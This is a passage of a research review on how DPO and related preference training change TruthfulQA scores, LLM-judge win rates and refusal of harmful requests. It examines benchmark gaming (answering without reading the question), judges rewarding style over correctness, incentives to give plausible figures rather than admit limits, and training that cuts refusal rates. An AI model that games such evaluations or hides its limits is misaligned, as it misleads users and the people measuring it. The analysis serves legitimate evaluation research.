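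Another version, MC1, pairs one true answer with four or five false ones and counts a question as correct if the model assigns the true answer the highest probability. The scores in the SimPO paper can't come from MC1, because one of them is 40.35%, which falls between the scores for 329 correct answers out of 817 (40.27%) and 330 (40.39%).

An average of probability shares doesn't measure calibration. A model that puts 60% of the probability on true answers for every question scores 60. A model that puts all of it on true answers for 60% of the questions gets the same score, even though it is completely confident in a falsehood on the other 40%.

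The test doesn't measure whether a model admits ignorance either. Every question has a known answer, and a model that writes nothing can't say "I don't know". The test is even less able to detect deception, because that requires an estimate of what the model believes. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that it would be hard to decide systematically whether a model "knows" an answer.

The TruthfulQA paper warns that a high score does not show that a model will be truthful in specialised fields, long texts or extended conversations, although a low score does indicate a weakness. Method papers mostly use the test in the less reliable way, treating a high score as a sign of success.

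### The gains in SimPO's appendix

The scores that Meng and colleagues report for two versions of Mistral-7B show how much depends on the starting model.

| Starting model | SFT | DPO | KTO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, fine-tuned on UltraChat | 40.35 | 53.06 | 56.60 | 50.68 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, already tuned by its developer | 66.81 | 66.71 | 68.45 | 68.40 |

Each question contributes a score between 0 and 1, so the standard error of an average over 817 questions is at most 1.75 points. The gains in the first row are far too large to be due to chance, but the gains in the second row could be.

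The two rows differ in their training data as well as their starting models. The first used UltraFeedback's own answers, while the second used answers written by the model itself and ranked by PairRM. DPO with the second kind of data still raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's score from 51.7 to 59.0, so it is more likely that the earlier tuning of Mistral-7B-Instruct had already produced most of the available gain.

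The ranking of methods is less stable. When Meng and colleagues replaced PairRM, which had labelled the preference pairs for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with a stronger reward model, DPO's score fell from 59.0 to 56.3 and SimPO's rose from 60.7 to 63.9. The change widened SimPO's lead from 1.7 points to about 7.5.

Meng and colleagues take SimPO's TruthfulQA scores as a sign of its potential for safety alignment, but this inference fails because a model's TruthfulQA score can rise while its safety falls sharply. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) used DPO to train Tülu 2 13B, an open chat model, on 14 preference datasets. With votes from Chatbot Arena, its TruthfulQA score rose slightly from 56.6 to 58.5, while its safety score fell from 91.8 to 67.3.

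### Were the test questions in the training data?

As Meng and colleagues guessed, UltraFeedback contains examples that emphasise truthfulness. In the original version of the dataset, some of these examples are TruthfulQA test questions. Cui and colleagues included all of TruthfulQA on purpose, partly because its reference answers would make it easier for GPT-4, the annotator, to judge honesty.

Cui and colleagues checked for contamination from AlpacaEval and two other sources by searching for shared sequences of 13 words. They removed 48 matches and advised users to check any other test sets themselves. The same search would have missed most TruthfulQA questions, because their median length is nine words.

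Some copies of UltraFeedback leave out the TruthfulQA questions. Meng and colleagues do not mention removing these questions when they describe their training data, so it is unclear whether their models trained on them.

The best evidence on whether this matters comes from Ivison and colleagues. Their model scored 56.6 on TruthfulQA before preference training, 55.7 after DPO on 811 TruthfulQA prompts alone, and 69.3 after DPO on 60,908 UltraFeedback comparisons. According to a footnote, the TruthfulQA prompts had been removed from the copy of UltraFeedback used in that last run, so its score does not show whether including them would have made a difference. The 811 prompts must have come from a fuller copy.

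The full run is therefore good evidence that training on UltraFeedback without the test questions can raise the score by 12.7 points. Non-answers don't explain the gain either, because Ivison and colleagues had their model write its answers and counted only those that two trained classifiers judged both true and informative.

The 811-prompt run suggests that a small amount of training on the test questions is not enough to raise the score. But the same questions might have more effect alongside 60,000 other comparisons, or on a score based on the probabilities of reference answers. So the comparison can't rule out contamination in the results of SimPO or any other model trained on the original dataset. A direct test would be to train the same model on UltraFeedback with and without the 811 prompts and score both versions. Removing the exact questions still leaves any discussion of the same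 misconceptions elsewhere in the data.

Results from another subset suggest that the model learned something more general. DPO on just 2,339 prompts from FalseQA, a collection of questions with false premises, raised the score to 60.8. Many TruthfulQA questions also invite the reader to accept something false, so learning to reject false premises could plausibly help the model answer them.

### Why another study found a fall

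In *More RLHF, More Trust?*, Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024) trained three Pythia models, with 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters, and Llama-7B on Anthropic-HH. They used SFT followed by either DPO or PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm usually used in RLHF. TruthfulQA accuracy fell by an average of 25%, mostly during SFT.

The 25% appears to be a relative change, like the paper's other headline figures. Its 31% improvement in ethics, for example, is a fall in error rate from 56.8% to about 39%. If so, a model with 40% accuracy would drop to 30%, not 15%.

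| Study | Model at first measurement | Preference data | What the test scores | TruthfulQA result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meng and colleagues | Mistral-7B after SFT | UltraFeedback | Probabilities of reference answers | 40.4 to 53.1 with DPO |
| Ivison and colleagues | Tülu 2 13B after SFT | UltraFeedback, without TruthfulQA prompts | Written answers | 56.6 to 69.3 with DPO |
| Ivison and colleagues | Tülu 2 13B after SFT | Anthropic-HH | Written answers | 56.6 to 65.6 with DPO |
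| Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju | Pythia and Llama-7B before SFT | Anthropic-HH | Choice from displayed options | Down 25% on average |

Preference data alone cannot explain the opposite signs, because Anthropic-HH was used in studies that found gains and in studies that found losses. The stage at which measurement starts matters more. Meng, Ivison and their colleagues start measuring after SFT, so their comparisons would miss a loss during SFT. Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju start from the pretrained model, so their headline figure combines the effects of SFT and preference optimization.

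SFT doesn't always lower the score. Ivison and colleagues report 32.7 for the Llama 2 model underlying Tülu 2 and 56.6 after SFT. Results may differ because of the example answers used in SFT. Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju trained their models to imitate the chosen answers in Anthropic-HH, which an earlier language model had generated. An answer can be chosen because the alternative is worse and still be a poor example to imitate.

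The amount of data and the algorithm can also affect whether training raises or lowers the score. Ivison and colleagues started with an SFT model that scored 56.6 and trained it on votes from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. DPO raised the score to 67.4 with 500,000 comparisons. With 60,908 comparisons, DPO lowered it to 56.2 and PPO lowered it to 54.2.

Part of the fall that Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju found may also come from their test format. They showed the model a question with several options and asked it to repeat the correct one. Before any fine-tuning, the smallest Pythia model repeated one of the options 91.8% of the time and Llama-7B always did, but they do not report this rate after training. A model that had learned to converse might answer truthfully in its own words and still be marked wrong. Even a reply in roughly the right format can be hard to mark. In the example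 they print, the model gives the number of the true option followed by the text of a false one.

### Passing without reading the question

That example also illustrates a flaw in the answer options. The question is whether more people are alive today or have died in the past, and three of the four options are differently worded versions of the claim that the living outnumber the dead, so a model could find the correct answer by picking the odd one out.

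Alex Turner, writing as TurnTrout (2025), showed in *Gaming TruthfulQA* that a simple decision tree could reach 79.6% accuracy on the multiple-choice test with the question hidden. In response, Lin, Chua and Evans (2025), in *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*, released a version with one true and one false answer per question, matched in format and length where possible.

Lin, Chua and Evans argue that the old results are probably still valid. They reason that if models had been exploiting the extra options, capable models should have scored higher on the old version, but nearly all scored higher on the new one. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because guessing gets 50% with two options and no more than 20% with five or six, so a model could gain from the odd-one-out trick and still do worse on the old version. Their finding that models perform very similarly on both versions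 is more reassuring.

The new version also has a flaw. *Judging by the Cover* (2026) describes a classifier that distinguishes true answers from false ones with 68.9% accuracy without using the question. It uses six features of an answer's wording, such as its length, its hedging and whether it opens with a negation. One reason it works is that 25% of the true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of the false ones.

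The odd-one-out trick can't have affected the scores in the SimPO paper, because the scoring method computes the probability of each answer without showing the model the others. But the wording of the answers could have affected them. If preference training makes a model more likely to hedge or to begin with "No", the probability of many true answers will rise even if the model is no better at recognising misconceptions. None of the method papers in the sample tests for this.

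In the original paper, Lin and colleagues included a suitable check, changing one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia. To use an invented example, "Can coughing effectively stop a heart attack?" might become "Can coughing effectively clear a throat?" A model that has only learned to contradict its user should do worse on the altered questions.

*Judging by the Cover* offers a newer, cleaned subset called TruthfulQA-476. It keeps 476 of the 790 pairs in the two-option version and reduces the wording classifier's accuracy to 52.2%. The ranking of 14 open models barely changes, with a rank correlation of 0.915, so the leak has probably not distorted comparisons between models very much. It may still have inflated the gains from preference training, which researchers could check by using both the full set and the subset to score the same model before and after training.

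### Truthfulness or general ability?

More capable models also tend to score higher on TruthfulQA. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) gave each of 26 chat models a capability score, the weighted combination of 12 standard tests that best captures the differences between models. Scores on the MC1 version of TruthfulQA had a rank correlation of 0.81 with this capability score and 0.83 with the amount of computing power used in training.

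For comparison, the capability score accounts for 70.8% of the variation in the tests that make it up, so its correlation with each test is typically about $\sqrt{0.708} = 0.84$. TruthfulQA therefore correlates with general capability about as strongly as an ordinary capability test does.

Lin, Chua and Evans reply that a good score requires both background knowledge and a "truthful orientation". If every developer trained models to be truthful, differences in score would mostly reflect knowledge, even though the training had worked. They also point out that base models, which have had no such training, score well below chat models of similar capability.

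Ren and colleagues also measured their correlation across different models, whereas a method paper compares one model before and after training. When Meng and colleagues trained Mistral-7B with DPO, its score on MMLU, a broad knowledge exam, fell from 60.1 to 58.5, while its TruthfulQA score rose by 12.7 points. Greater general knowledge is unlikely to explain that gain.

Ren and colleagues' results are more damaging to the idea that TruthfulQA can stand in for honesty. They also tested sycophancy, the tendency to repeat back the answer a user prefers, and more capable models did worse. Resistance to sycophancy had a correlation of −0.67 with capability. If the same models took both tests, these two correlations limit the possible correlation between TruthfulQA and resistance to sycophancy, which can be no higher than

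$$(0.81)(-0.67) + \sqrt{(1 - 0.81^2)(1 - 0.67^2)} \approx -0.11.$$

The models with better TruthfulQA scores therefore tended to be more sycophantic. Models with better scores can also be less well calibrated. Chat models score higher on TruthfulQA than base models of similar capability, but Ren and colleagues found that the chat models' calibration error was 11.5% higher on average.

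## How well do win rates track truthfulness and safety?

Win rates match human votes fairly well, but they are a poor guide to how much a model knows or how safely it behaves. The most direct evidence comes from *Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues, 2024; presented at ICLR 2025), which compared benchmark scores, tested what LLM judges reward, and measured models before and after DPO. In its DPO runs, win rates rose and knowledge fell, while safety mostly held steady or improved.

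### Agreement with voters and with answer keys

Feuer and colleagues correlated the scores of eight leading models on four benchmarks. Arena-Hard uses preferences from an LLM judge, and Chatbot Arena uses preferences from human visitors. LiveBench and HELM use questions with reference answers.

| Pair of benchmarks | Correlation |
|---|---|
| LiveBench and HELM | 0.94 |
| Arena-Hard and Chatbot Arena | 0.81 |
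| HELM and Chatbot Arena | 0.68 |
| LiveBench and Chatbot Arena | 0.65 |
| LiveBench and Arena-Hard | 0.51 |
| HELM and Arena-Hard | 0.40 |

The two preference benchmarks agree with each other, as do the two with answer keys, but agreement between the two pairs is weaker. Arena-Hard agrees least with the benchmarks that have answer keys, which suggests that an LLM judge misses some of the information about accuracy that human votes contain.

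Eight models are too few to be confident about this. The 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.40 runs from about −0.42 to 0.86, and the interval for 0.81 runs from about 0.25 to 0.96, so they overlap heavily. All eight models were also strong, and correlations tend to be lower among models of similar strength. LiveBench mostly tests abilities such as coding, mathematics and reasoning, so a higher correlation with it would not be evidence that win rates track honesty or refusal.

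### Five criteria, one verdict

Feuer and colleagues rewrote Arena-Hard's judging instructions to find out what judges reward. The judge compared two answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, then gave an overall verdict. Four judges, three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, assessed a range of models. For each judge, Feuer and colleagues correlated the models' scores on each criterion with their overall scores.

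| Criterion | Average correlation with overall score |
|---|---|
| Style | 0.999 |
| Completeness | 0.963 |
| Correctness | 0.881 |
| Safety | 0.727 |
| Conciseness | 0.114 |

Feuer and colleagues conclude that judges put style ahead of factuality and safety. The scores are consistent with that, but they could also arise if the judge picked the better answer overall and then gave it a high mark for style. The instructions define good style as varied and conversational, without long lists, generic introductions or "pat summaries". The top-scoring model was Llama-3-8B, trained on the Magpie dataset and then with DPO. Its printed sample answer opens with "What a fantastic idea!", continues through seven lists or sections with headings, and ends by wishing the user good luck. A judge that applied the definition strictly would have marked this answer down for style.

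The criteria are also hard to separate statistically. A follow-up paper, *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (Feuer, Tseng and colleagues, 2025), found rank correlations above 0.93 between most pairs of criteria. If models that score high on style nearly always score high on correctness too, correlations with the overall score can't show which of the two influenced the judge's overall score.

The follow-up also measured how much of the variation in individual verdicts the five criterion scores could explain. They left 26% unexplained when GPT-4o-mini was the judge, 45% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, and 90% for a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 with its reasoning turned off. This is compatible with the near-perfect correlation for style, because a model's score averages hundreds of verdicts and much of the noise cancels out. Once Arena-Hard's usual procedure had turned the verdicts into a ranking,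 the five criteria explained 99.8% of the variation, so a ranking can be stable even when the verdicts behind it don't follow the stated criteria.

When Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues analysed 12,000 judgments by GPT-4o, the factors underlying the five criteria explained only 4% of the variation in safety marks, compared with 87% for style. Most models also had nearly identical safety scores, so the correlation of 0.727 is weak evidence that safe behaviour raises win rates. One of the models, OPT-125M, was tiny by current standards, and a model that does badly on almost everything can raise all of these correlations.

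Another limitation is that Feuer and colleagues used rewritten instructions for the judge, so their correlations can't be applied directly to the Arena-Hard scores in method papers. Arena-Hard's standard prompt has the judge write its own answer first and correct any mistakes in the two it is comparing, and doesn't mention safety. The rewritten prompt adds safety and forbids the judge from writing its own answer. Feuer and colleagues found that leaving out the judge's own answer made little difference, but that changing the instructions as a whole was one of the two changes that affected scores most.

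### One false fact and a rude rewrite

The altered-answer experiment gives better evidence of cause and effect. Feuer and colleagues made the same kind of change to all of the Magpie model's answers and had GPT-4o-mini judge them again. They report each loss as a percentage of the original score. The last column below applies those losses to an invented starting score of 40.

| Change to every answer | Extent of the change | Loss | A score of 40 becomes |
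|---|---|---|---|
| Repetitive vocabulary | Whole answer | 8% | 36.8 |
| A factual error | One important fact | 13% | 34.8 |
| Compression | Whole answer | 63% | 14.8 |
| Sarcasm | Whole answer | 96% | 1.6 |

The comparison between 13% and 96% is unfair because the researchers altered the sarcastic answers much more than the incorrect ones. They made each error by hand, changing a single fact. In their printed example, the only change to a long plan for a chatbot is one bullet point, which now recommends formatting data inconsistently "to facilitate easy querying". For the sarcastic version, they told GPT-4o-mini to make the whole answer as "rude and jeering as possible" and to try to annoy the reader. A sensible person might also prefer a long answer with one mistake to one that is rude throughout. A fairer test would compare one false sentence with one sarcastic sentence, or an answer that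 is wrong throughout with one that is rude throughout, and would include human judges.

The compression result is stronger evidence that the judge is unreliable. The compressed sample keeps nearly all of the technical advice, but its score fell by 63%. The judge was instructed not to favour longer responses and told that short answers typically score higher on correctness. Some of the drop may be due to explanations that compression removed, but a judge that followed its instructions should have given the shorter answers some credit for conciseness.

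The experiment shows that a model can have an important error in every answer and lose only about an eighth of its Arena-Hard score. Competing methods often differ by more than that. A method could therefore make a model less accurate and still score higher than a competing method, if the judge rated the model's answers better in other ways.

### Bold type, length and newer judges

Formatting is one such way. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong et al., 2025) isolated its effect by collecting answers with a particular feature and removing only that feature, which gave 200 pairs for each one. Because the words were otherwise the same, an unbiased judge would prefer the formatted version about 50% of the time. GPT-4 Turbo, the standard AlpacaEval 2 judge, preferred it 89.5% of the time for bold type, 86.75% for emojis and 75.75% for lists.

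AlpacaEval's records fit this pattern. Across 258 models, 43% of winning answers and 17% of losing answers contained bold type. Better models may use more bold type, so these figures are weaker evidence than the matched pairs. Human voters in Chatbot Arena also favoured bold type, but by a much smaller margin (7.6% to 4.5%).

A length-controlled win rate would not remove this bias, because it adjusts only for length. Even that adjustment depends on an assumption. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) shows that comparisons alone can't separate an answer's quality from the judge's preference for a style of presentation. Longer answers may win because they are better or because the judge favors length, and the verdicts look the same in both cases.

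Biases of this kind can also get into training. Zhang and colleagues took a reward model with no preference for lists (51%) and retrained it with extra examples, amounting to 0.7% of the data, in which the answer with a list always won. This raised its preference for lists to 77.5%. Chat models trained with DPO on labels from such biased reward models used more lists and bold type. When the judge in the final test has similar biases, the win rate can rise without any improvement in the content of the answers.

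Feuer and colleagues added references to a model's answers to test whether this would raise the model's score with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, but the score fell by nearly half. The judge often described the citations as unnecessary. In Zhang's test, GPT-4 Turbo had preferred answers with links 87.25% of the time, but those links were part of the original answers, whereas many of the references Feuer and colleagues added had little to do with the question.

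Newer judges are less easily swayed by length. In a test of fifteen judges, *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* found a strong preference for wordy answers among cheap judges and none among frontier ones. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports a similar trend among eight judges on LLMBar, which tests whether a judge can tell which of two answers follows the instructions. Harmless padding produced a bias of 0.547 in Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model, but only about 0.13 in MiniMax-M2.7, a much stronger one. More accurate judges also changed their verdicts less often when the two answers swapped places (a correlation of −0.957), though MiniMax-M2.7 still changed 14.7% of its verdicts.

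It is less clear whether newer judges reward factual accuracy more. A judge that ignores padding should choose the worse answer less often, and a more knowledgeable judge should recognise more errors. But LLMBar tests judgments about following instructions, and a judge can be good at those without noticing a wrong date. Two recent reviews describe biases that bear more directly on truth. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) discusses findings that judges may favour text familiar to them over more accurate text. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) includes "fallacy oversight", in which a judge overlooks faulty reasoning because the final result is right. Both draw largely on studies of judges from 2023 to 2025, so they can't show how the best judges of late 2026 behave. Repeating the altered-answer experiment with one of those newer judges, using errors and rudeness of equal extent,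 would be an inexpensive way to find out.

Even a judge that detected every false statement would reward truthfulness rather than honesty, because it is given only the answer and not the evidence available to the model.

### Before and after DPO

Feuer and colleagues also measured how preference optimization changes a model's scores. They built SOS-Bench, which combines 19 existing benchmarks and about 152,000 test items into three scores, for world knowledge, instruction following and safety. They then compared versions of Llama-3-8B trained with SFT on three datasets, before and after DPO on UltraFeedback.

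| SFT dataset | World knowledge | Instruction following | Safety | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu | 25.5 to 24.5 | 43.8 to 44.5 | 50.6 to 51.0 | 4.3 to 12.4 |
| Magpie | 23.6 to 21.8 | 36.6 to 38.5 | 43.9 to 48.9 | 18.0 to 40.8 |
| UltraChat | 23.2 to 21.4 | 41.4 to 39.4 | 47.9 to 48.5 | 9.2 to 13.8 |

Safety rose in all three of these runs, by 5.0 points for Magpie, which also had by far the largest gain on Arena-Hard, and by less than a point for the other two. World knowledge fell in all three, by 1.0 to 1.8 points, with a margin of error of about half a point on each score. The changes in instruction following are small enough to be due to chance.

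The differences between models are more worrying than the changes DPO made to each one. Before DPO, the Tulu model had the lowest Arena-Hard score of the three and the highest score on everything else. After DPO, the Magpie model scored 40.8 on Arena-Hard and Tulu scored 12.4, so someone choosing by Arena-Hard would pick Magpie. But Magpie scored lower than Tulu on knowledge, instruction following and safety, even compared with Tulu before DPO.

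The main table gives a safety score of 48.5 for the UltraChat model after DPO, but an appendix comparing five preference optimization methods shows DPO lowering the score from 47.9 to 46.8. The other DPO scores match in both places, so one of the safety figures must be wrong. The appendix gives 48.5 as the score for IPO, which suggests that this number was copied into the main table by mistake. If so, safety rose in two of the three DPO runs and fell by about a point in the third.

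| Method, on the UltraChat model | World knowledge | Safety | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| KTO | 22.1 | 47.4 | 10.6 |
| ORPO | 23.6 | 43.1 | 11.5 |
| R-DPO (DPO with a length penalty) | 21.7 | 47.4 | 13.6 |
| DPO | 21.4 | 46.8 | 13.8 |
| IPO | 21.3 | 48.5 | 15.7 |

Methods with higher Arena-Hard scores have lower world knowledge scores, except that the order of KTO and ORPO is reversed. Safety shows no such pattern. IPO scores highest on both safety and Arena-Hard, while ORPO scores higher than the SFT model on Arena-Hard but 4.8 points lower on safety, a drop that readers could not have inferred from the Arena-Hard scores alone.

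### What the two proxies measure

Feuer and colleagues use world knowledge to measure honesty. They acknowledge that honesty involves more than knowledge, but argue that a model can't tell the truth if it doesn't know it. World knowledge is therefore a reasonable but partial proxy for truthfulness, and a poor one for honesty. As with Natural Questions, models get no credit on the world-knowledge score for admitting ignorance. The score also includes coding, mathematics and logic puzzles, and more than half of its questions come from a single exam, MMLU-Pro. The drops after DPO therefore show that the models got slightly worse at exams, not that they became more willing to mislead. In SimPO's appendix, DPO on Mistral-7B lowered the score on a similar exam but raised the TruthfulQA score, so exam performance and truthfulness can move in opposite directions.

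The safety score also combines twelve tests, with about 129,000 questions in total. About 45% come from BBQ, which tests for social bias and contains no dangerous requests. StrongREJECT, which tests dangerous requests, has 310. The reported margin of error is about the size that pooling all the questions would produce. If they were pooled, BBQ dominates the average, and a large change in refusals could barely affect it. Another test, WMDP, asks about hazardous knowledge and counts wrong answers as safe, so a model can raise its safety score by knowing less. WMDP supplies only 3% of the questions, so this can't explain much of Magpie's 5.0 points, but it shows why a single safety score should be broken down by test.

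All the DPO runs used an 8-billion-parameter model, and Feuer and colleagues mention earlier work suggesting that only small models lose knowledge in this way. The results may therefore not apply to the large models that companies deploy, but the size is about right for judging method papers, which mostly use models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. The choice of preference data is a bigger limitation, since every run used UltraFeedback.

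### Few harmful requests to refuse

For refusal, the content of the benchmarks matters more than the judge. What is known about AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard suggests that both contain very few harmful prompts, though there appears to be no published count.

Arena-Hard favours difficult, practical prompts. According to *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024), its designers started with 200,000 Chatbot Arena prompts and had GPT-4 Turbo score each one for qualities such as complexity, creativity and the need for technical accuracy. They discarded low-scoring prompts and topics, then selected 500 prompts from the rest. Feuer and colleagues sorted the benchmark's 250 topics into eleven groups, most of them technical, such as web development, data science and mathematics. No group was for harmful requests, though the one for cybersecurity and cryptography might include some risky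 ones.

*Safety Game* (2025) tested for over-refusal using 100 of AlpacaEval's 805 prompts, including some chosen because an overcautious filter might reject them. Llama Guard's estimates of the probability that an answer was unsafe ranged from 0.1% to 4%, which *Safety Game* attributes to the prompts being benign. Because the sample was selected, it can't show how many of the 805 prompts test safety, but it contains no sign that AlpacaEval implicitly does so.

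A few harmful prompts would barely change a win rate even if every refusal lost. *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation* (Pasch, 2025) estimated how much refusing lowers an answer's win rate. Pasch used a trained classifier to find refusals among nearly 50,000 pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena, then compared the users' votes with the verdicts of two LLM judges. The table shows the share of comparisons that each kind of answer won, and some of the rest were ties.

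| Kind of answer | Users | GPT-4o | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 36% | 46% | 50% |
| Refusal on ethical grounds | 8% | 31% | 27% |
| Refusal for technical reasons | 16% | 27% | 24% |

Pasch found that an ethical refusal lowered an answer's chance of winning by 32 percentage points when users were the judges, 23 when Llama was and 12 when GPT-4o was, after adjusting for length and other features of the two answers. If 1% of a benchmark's prompts were harmful and GPT-4o was the judge, a model that went from refusing all the harmful prompts to refusing none would raise its win rate by about 0.12 points. That change would be too small to detect on Arena-Hard, where the margin of error can be as large as 4 points.

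LLM judges thus rate refusals higher than people do, but they still prefer an ordinary answer on average. Pasch does not say which side is right, and we can't tell from his data because he did not record whether each refused request was harmful. That matters because people are right to vote against a refusal when the request is harmless, such as how to kill a frozen process.

Users also don't always react badly to a refusal. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, points out that Pasch's earlier work on these votes did not isolate the effect of the refusal itself. Kireyev compared cases where a chatbot refused a prompt with cases where it answered a nearly identical one, and checked whether the user sent another message. A refusal made another message 3 to 17 percentage points less likely in seven of thirteen combinations of model and dataset, and had no clear effect in the other six. Leaving a conversation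 is not the same as voting against an answer, but the results suggest that how badly users react to a refusal depends heavily on the model and who is using it.

Pasch's technical refusals, such as "I can't answer because I lack real-time data", are relevant to honesty because they state a limitation of the model. GPT-4o and users both penalised them by 20 points, and Llama by 29. Some deserved the penalty, since a model may claim a limitation it doesn't have. But when the limitation is real, a model that learns to give a plausible figure instead of disclosing the limitation will probably win more often.

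## When did preference training weaken refusal of harmful requests?

Preference training has sharply lowered refusal in some experiments and left it roughly unchanged in others, depending mainly on the training data and the starting model. DPO on votes from Chatbot Arena made one chat model better at following instructions but much less safe. DPO on UltraFeedback improved the same model's instruction following even more, without lowering its safety score. In another experiment, DPO intended to teach a model to refuse cut its refusal rate by more than half.

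### How the chosen answer can become less likely

The DPO loss depends only on the gap between the log-ratios of the chosen and rejected answers. The gap can widen while both answers become less likely, as long as the rejected answer's probability falls faster. The lost probability then goes to answers outside the pair, which do not appear in the loss.

In a hypothetical example, a model can respond to a harmful request with a polite refusal, a blunt refusal or compliance. The training pair marks the polite refusal as better than the blunt one and does not include compliance. The table shows two possible results of training with $\beta = 0.1$.

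| Answer | Before training | Result A | Result B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite refusal (chosen) | 50% | 77% | 30% |
| Blunt refusal (rejected) | 40% | 13% | 5% |
| Compliance (not in the pair) | 10% | 10% | 65% |
| Total refusals | 90% | 90% | 35% |
| DPO loss | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.62 |

In both results, the chosen answer is about six times as likely as the rejected one, so the loss is the same. But the model in result B complies with most harmful requests.

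In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term "likelihood displacement" for cases where the loss falls but the average log-probability of the chosen answers falls too. This is benign if the probability moves to equally good answers, such as a rewording of the chosen one, but catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones, such as answers with the opposite meaning.

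They produced both kinds with a single prompt and one-word answers. The model had to say whether it agreed with a statement in the prompt. When they trained OLMo-1B, a small open model, to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 96% to 27% at its lowest, but variants such as "yes" with a space in front became more likely. When they trained it to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 85% to 1%, and "Yes" was among the words that became more likely.

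The harm can be temporary. With IPO instead of DPO, the probability of "Yes" had risen by about 50 percentage points after 25 training steps, but by step 100 nearly all the increase had gone to "no" with a leading space. Stopping at step 25 would have left a model that often said the opposite of what it was trained to say.

Training a model to prefer "No" over "Never" can make "Yes" more likely because the model represents each token as a vector, and tokens with similar meanings tend to have similar vectors. Razin and colleagues prove, in a simplified setting, that a third token gains most when its vector points in the same direction as the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's. Suppose each vector were a single number for how negative the word is, with "Never" at 3, "No" at 2 and "Yes" at −2. The chosen word minus the rejected word is $2 - 3 = -1$, and multiplying this by the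 score for "Yes" gives +2, so training pushes "Yes" up. Real vectors have many dimensions, and training also pushes the chosen token up directly, so the result is not always this bad.

### Measuring the similarity of a pair

For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derive a measure of how likely a pair is to cause displacement, the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score:

$$\text{CHES} = s_w \cdot s_l - \lVert s_w \rVert^2$$

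Before writing each token, the model computes an internal vector that summarises the prompt and the answer so far. $s_w$ is the sum of these vectors over the chosen answer, and $s_l$ is the sum over the rejected answer. The score is high when $s_w$ and $s_l$ point in similar directions and $s_l$ is large.

In an invented two-dimensional example, $s_w = (3, 1)$. A similar rejected answer with $s_l = (3, 2)$ gives a score of $11 - 10 = 1$. A very different one with $s_l = (-1, 3)$ gives $0 - 10 = -10$, so the theory predicts less displacement for the second answer.

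Razin and colleagues tested this prediction on UltraFeedback. They ranked pairs by CHES score, selected 512 pairs at each of five points in the ranking, and trained a model on each group separately. In all three models they tried, the higher a group's CHES score, the greater the displacement. Training made the chosen answers less probable in the highest-scoring group and more probable in the lowest. Edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one text into the other, did not predict displacement.

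Displacement therefore happens on general-purpose data too, but Razin and colleagues point out that DPO has often improved instruction following in practice, which suggests that much of the displacement is benign. Still, a falling loss doesn't show that a model is safe. In *Improving Safety Alignment via Balanced Direct Preference Optimization*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) even found that models trained on the half of a safety dataset that produced wider gaps between chosen and rejected answers were less safe than models trained on the other half.

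### Training to refuse, with fewer refusals

The main experiment in *Unintentional Unalignment* used two chat models that already refused most harmful requests. Each model wrote two answers to every unsafe prompt in SORRY-Bench, a refusal test. Razin and colleagues used a judge model to label each answer as a refusal or a non-refusal, and always marked a refusal as preferred over a non-refusal. When both answers had the same label, PairRM picked the preferred one. They then trained each model with DPO on its own pairs.

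| Model | Refusal rate before DPO | Refusal rate after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 74.4% | 33.4% |
| Gemma-2B-IT | 80.5% | 54.8% |

These rates are for the training prompts, but refusal fell by similar amounts on held-out test prompts. The likely cause is that both answers were refusals for more than 70% of the prompts, so most pairs trained the model to prefer one refusal to another. PairRM's ranking of refusals doesn't explain the fall, because breaking ties at random gave similar results. Refusal also fell when Razin and colleagues trained only on pairs of two compliant answers.

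Razin and colleagues solved the problem by filtering the data. When they kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores, DPO raised the refusal rate. Keeping up to 15% also worked, but when they kept more, DPO lowered the refusal rate again. Adding a supervised loss term that directly rewards the chosen answer also prevented the fall, but it raised the refusal rate less than filtering did. A developer who collects pairs that each contain one refusal and one compliant answer would have fewer to discard.

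All of this data concerned refusals, and Razin and colleagues did not measure win rate. Their experiment is strong evidence that DPO can damage the behaviour it is meant to teach, but it can't show that refusal fell in exchange for a higher win rate.

The same kind of pair could easily arise in self-play, where the model being trained writes both answers. If a general prompt set includes a harmful request and the model refuses both times, the pair consists of two refusals. How much this matters would depend on the number of such prompts and the rest of the data.

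### Refusal after DPO on UltraFeedback

Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) give more direct evidence about general-purpose training in *Similar Models Learn Differently*. They started with an early version of OLMo-2-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, taken after 49 billion tokens of training. They continued pretraining on 500 million tokens of web text, then fine-tuned the model on 100,000 instruction examples, some of which taught it to refuse. The fine-tuned model refused an average of 89.5% of harmful requests across three tests. DPO on 60,000 UltraFeedback pairs then lowered that average by 32.2 points, to about 57%.

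A second version of the model differed only in the last 500 million tokens of pretraining, which contained harmful scenarios, unsafe draft answers and critiques of them.

| Harmful-request test | Points lost, web text last | Points lost, safety text last |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 11.7 | 8.4 |
| BeaverTails | 33.0 | 27.8 |
| XSTest, harmful prompts | 51.9 | 35.7 |
| Average | 32.2 | 24.0 |

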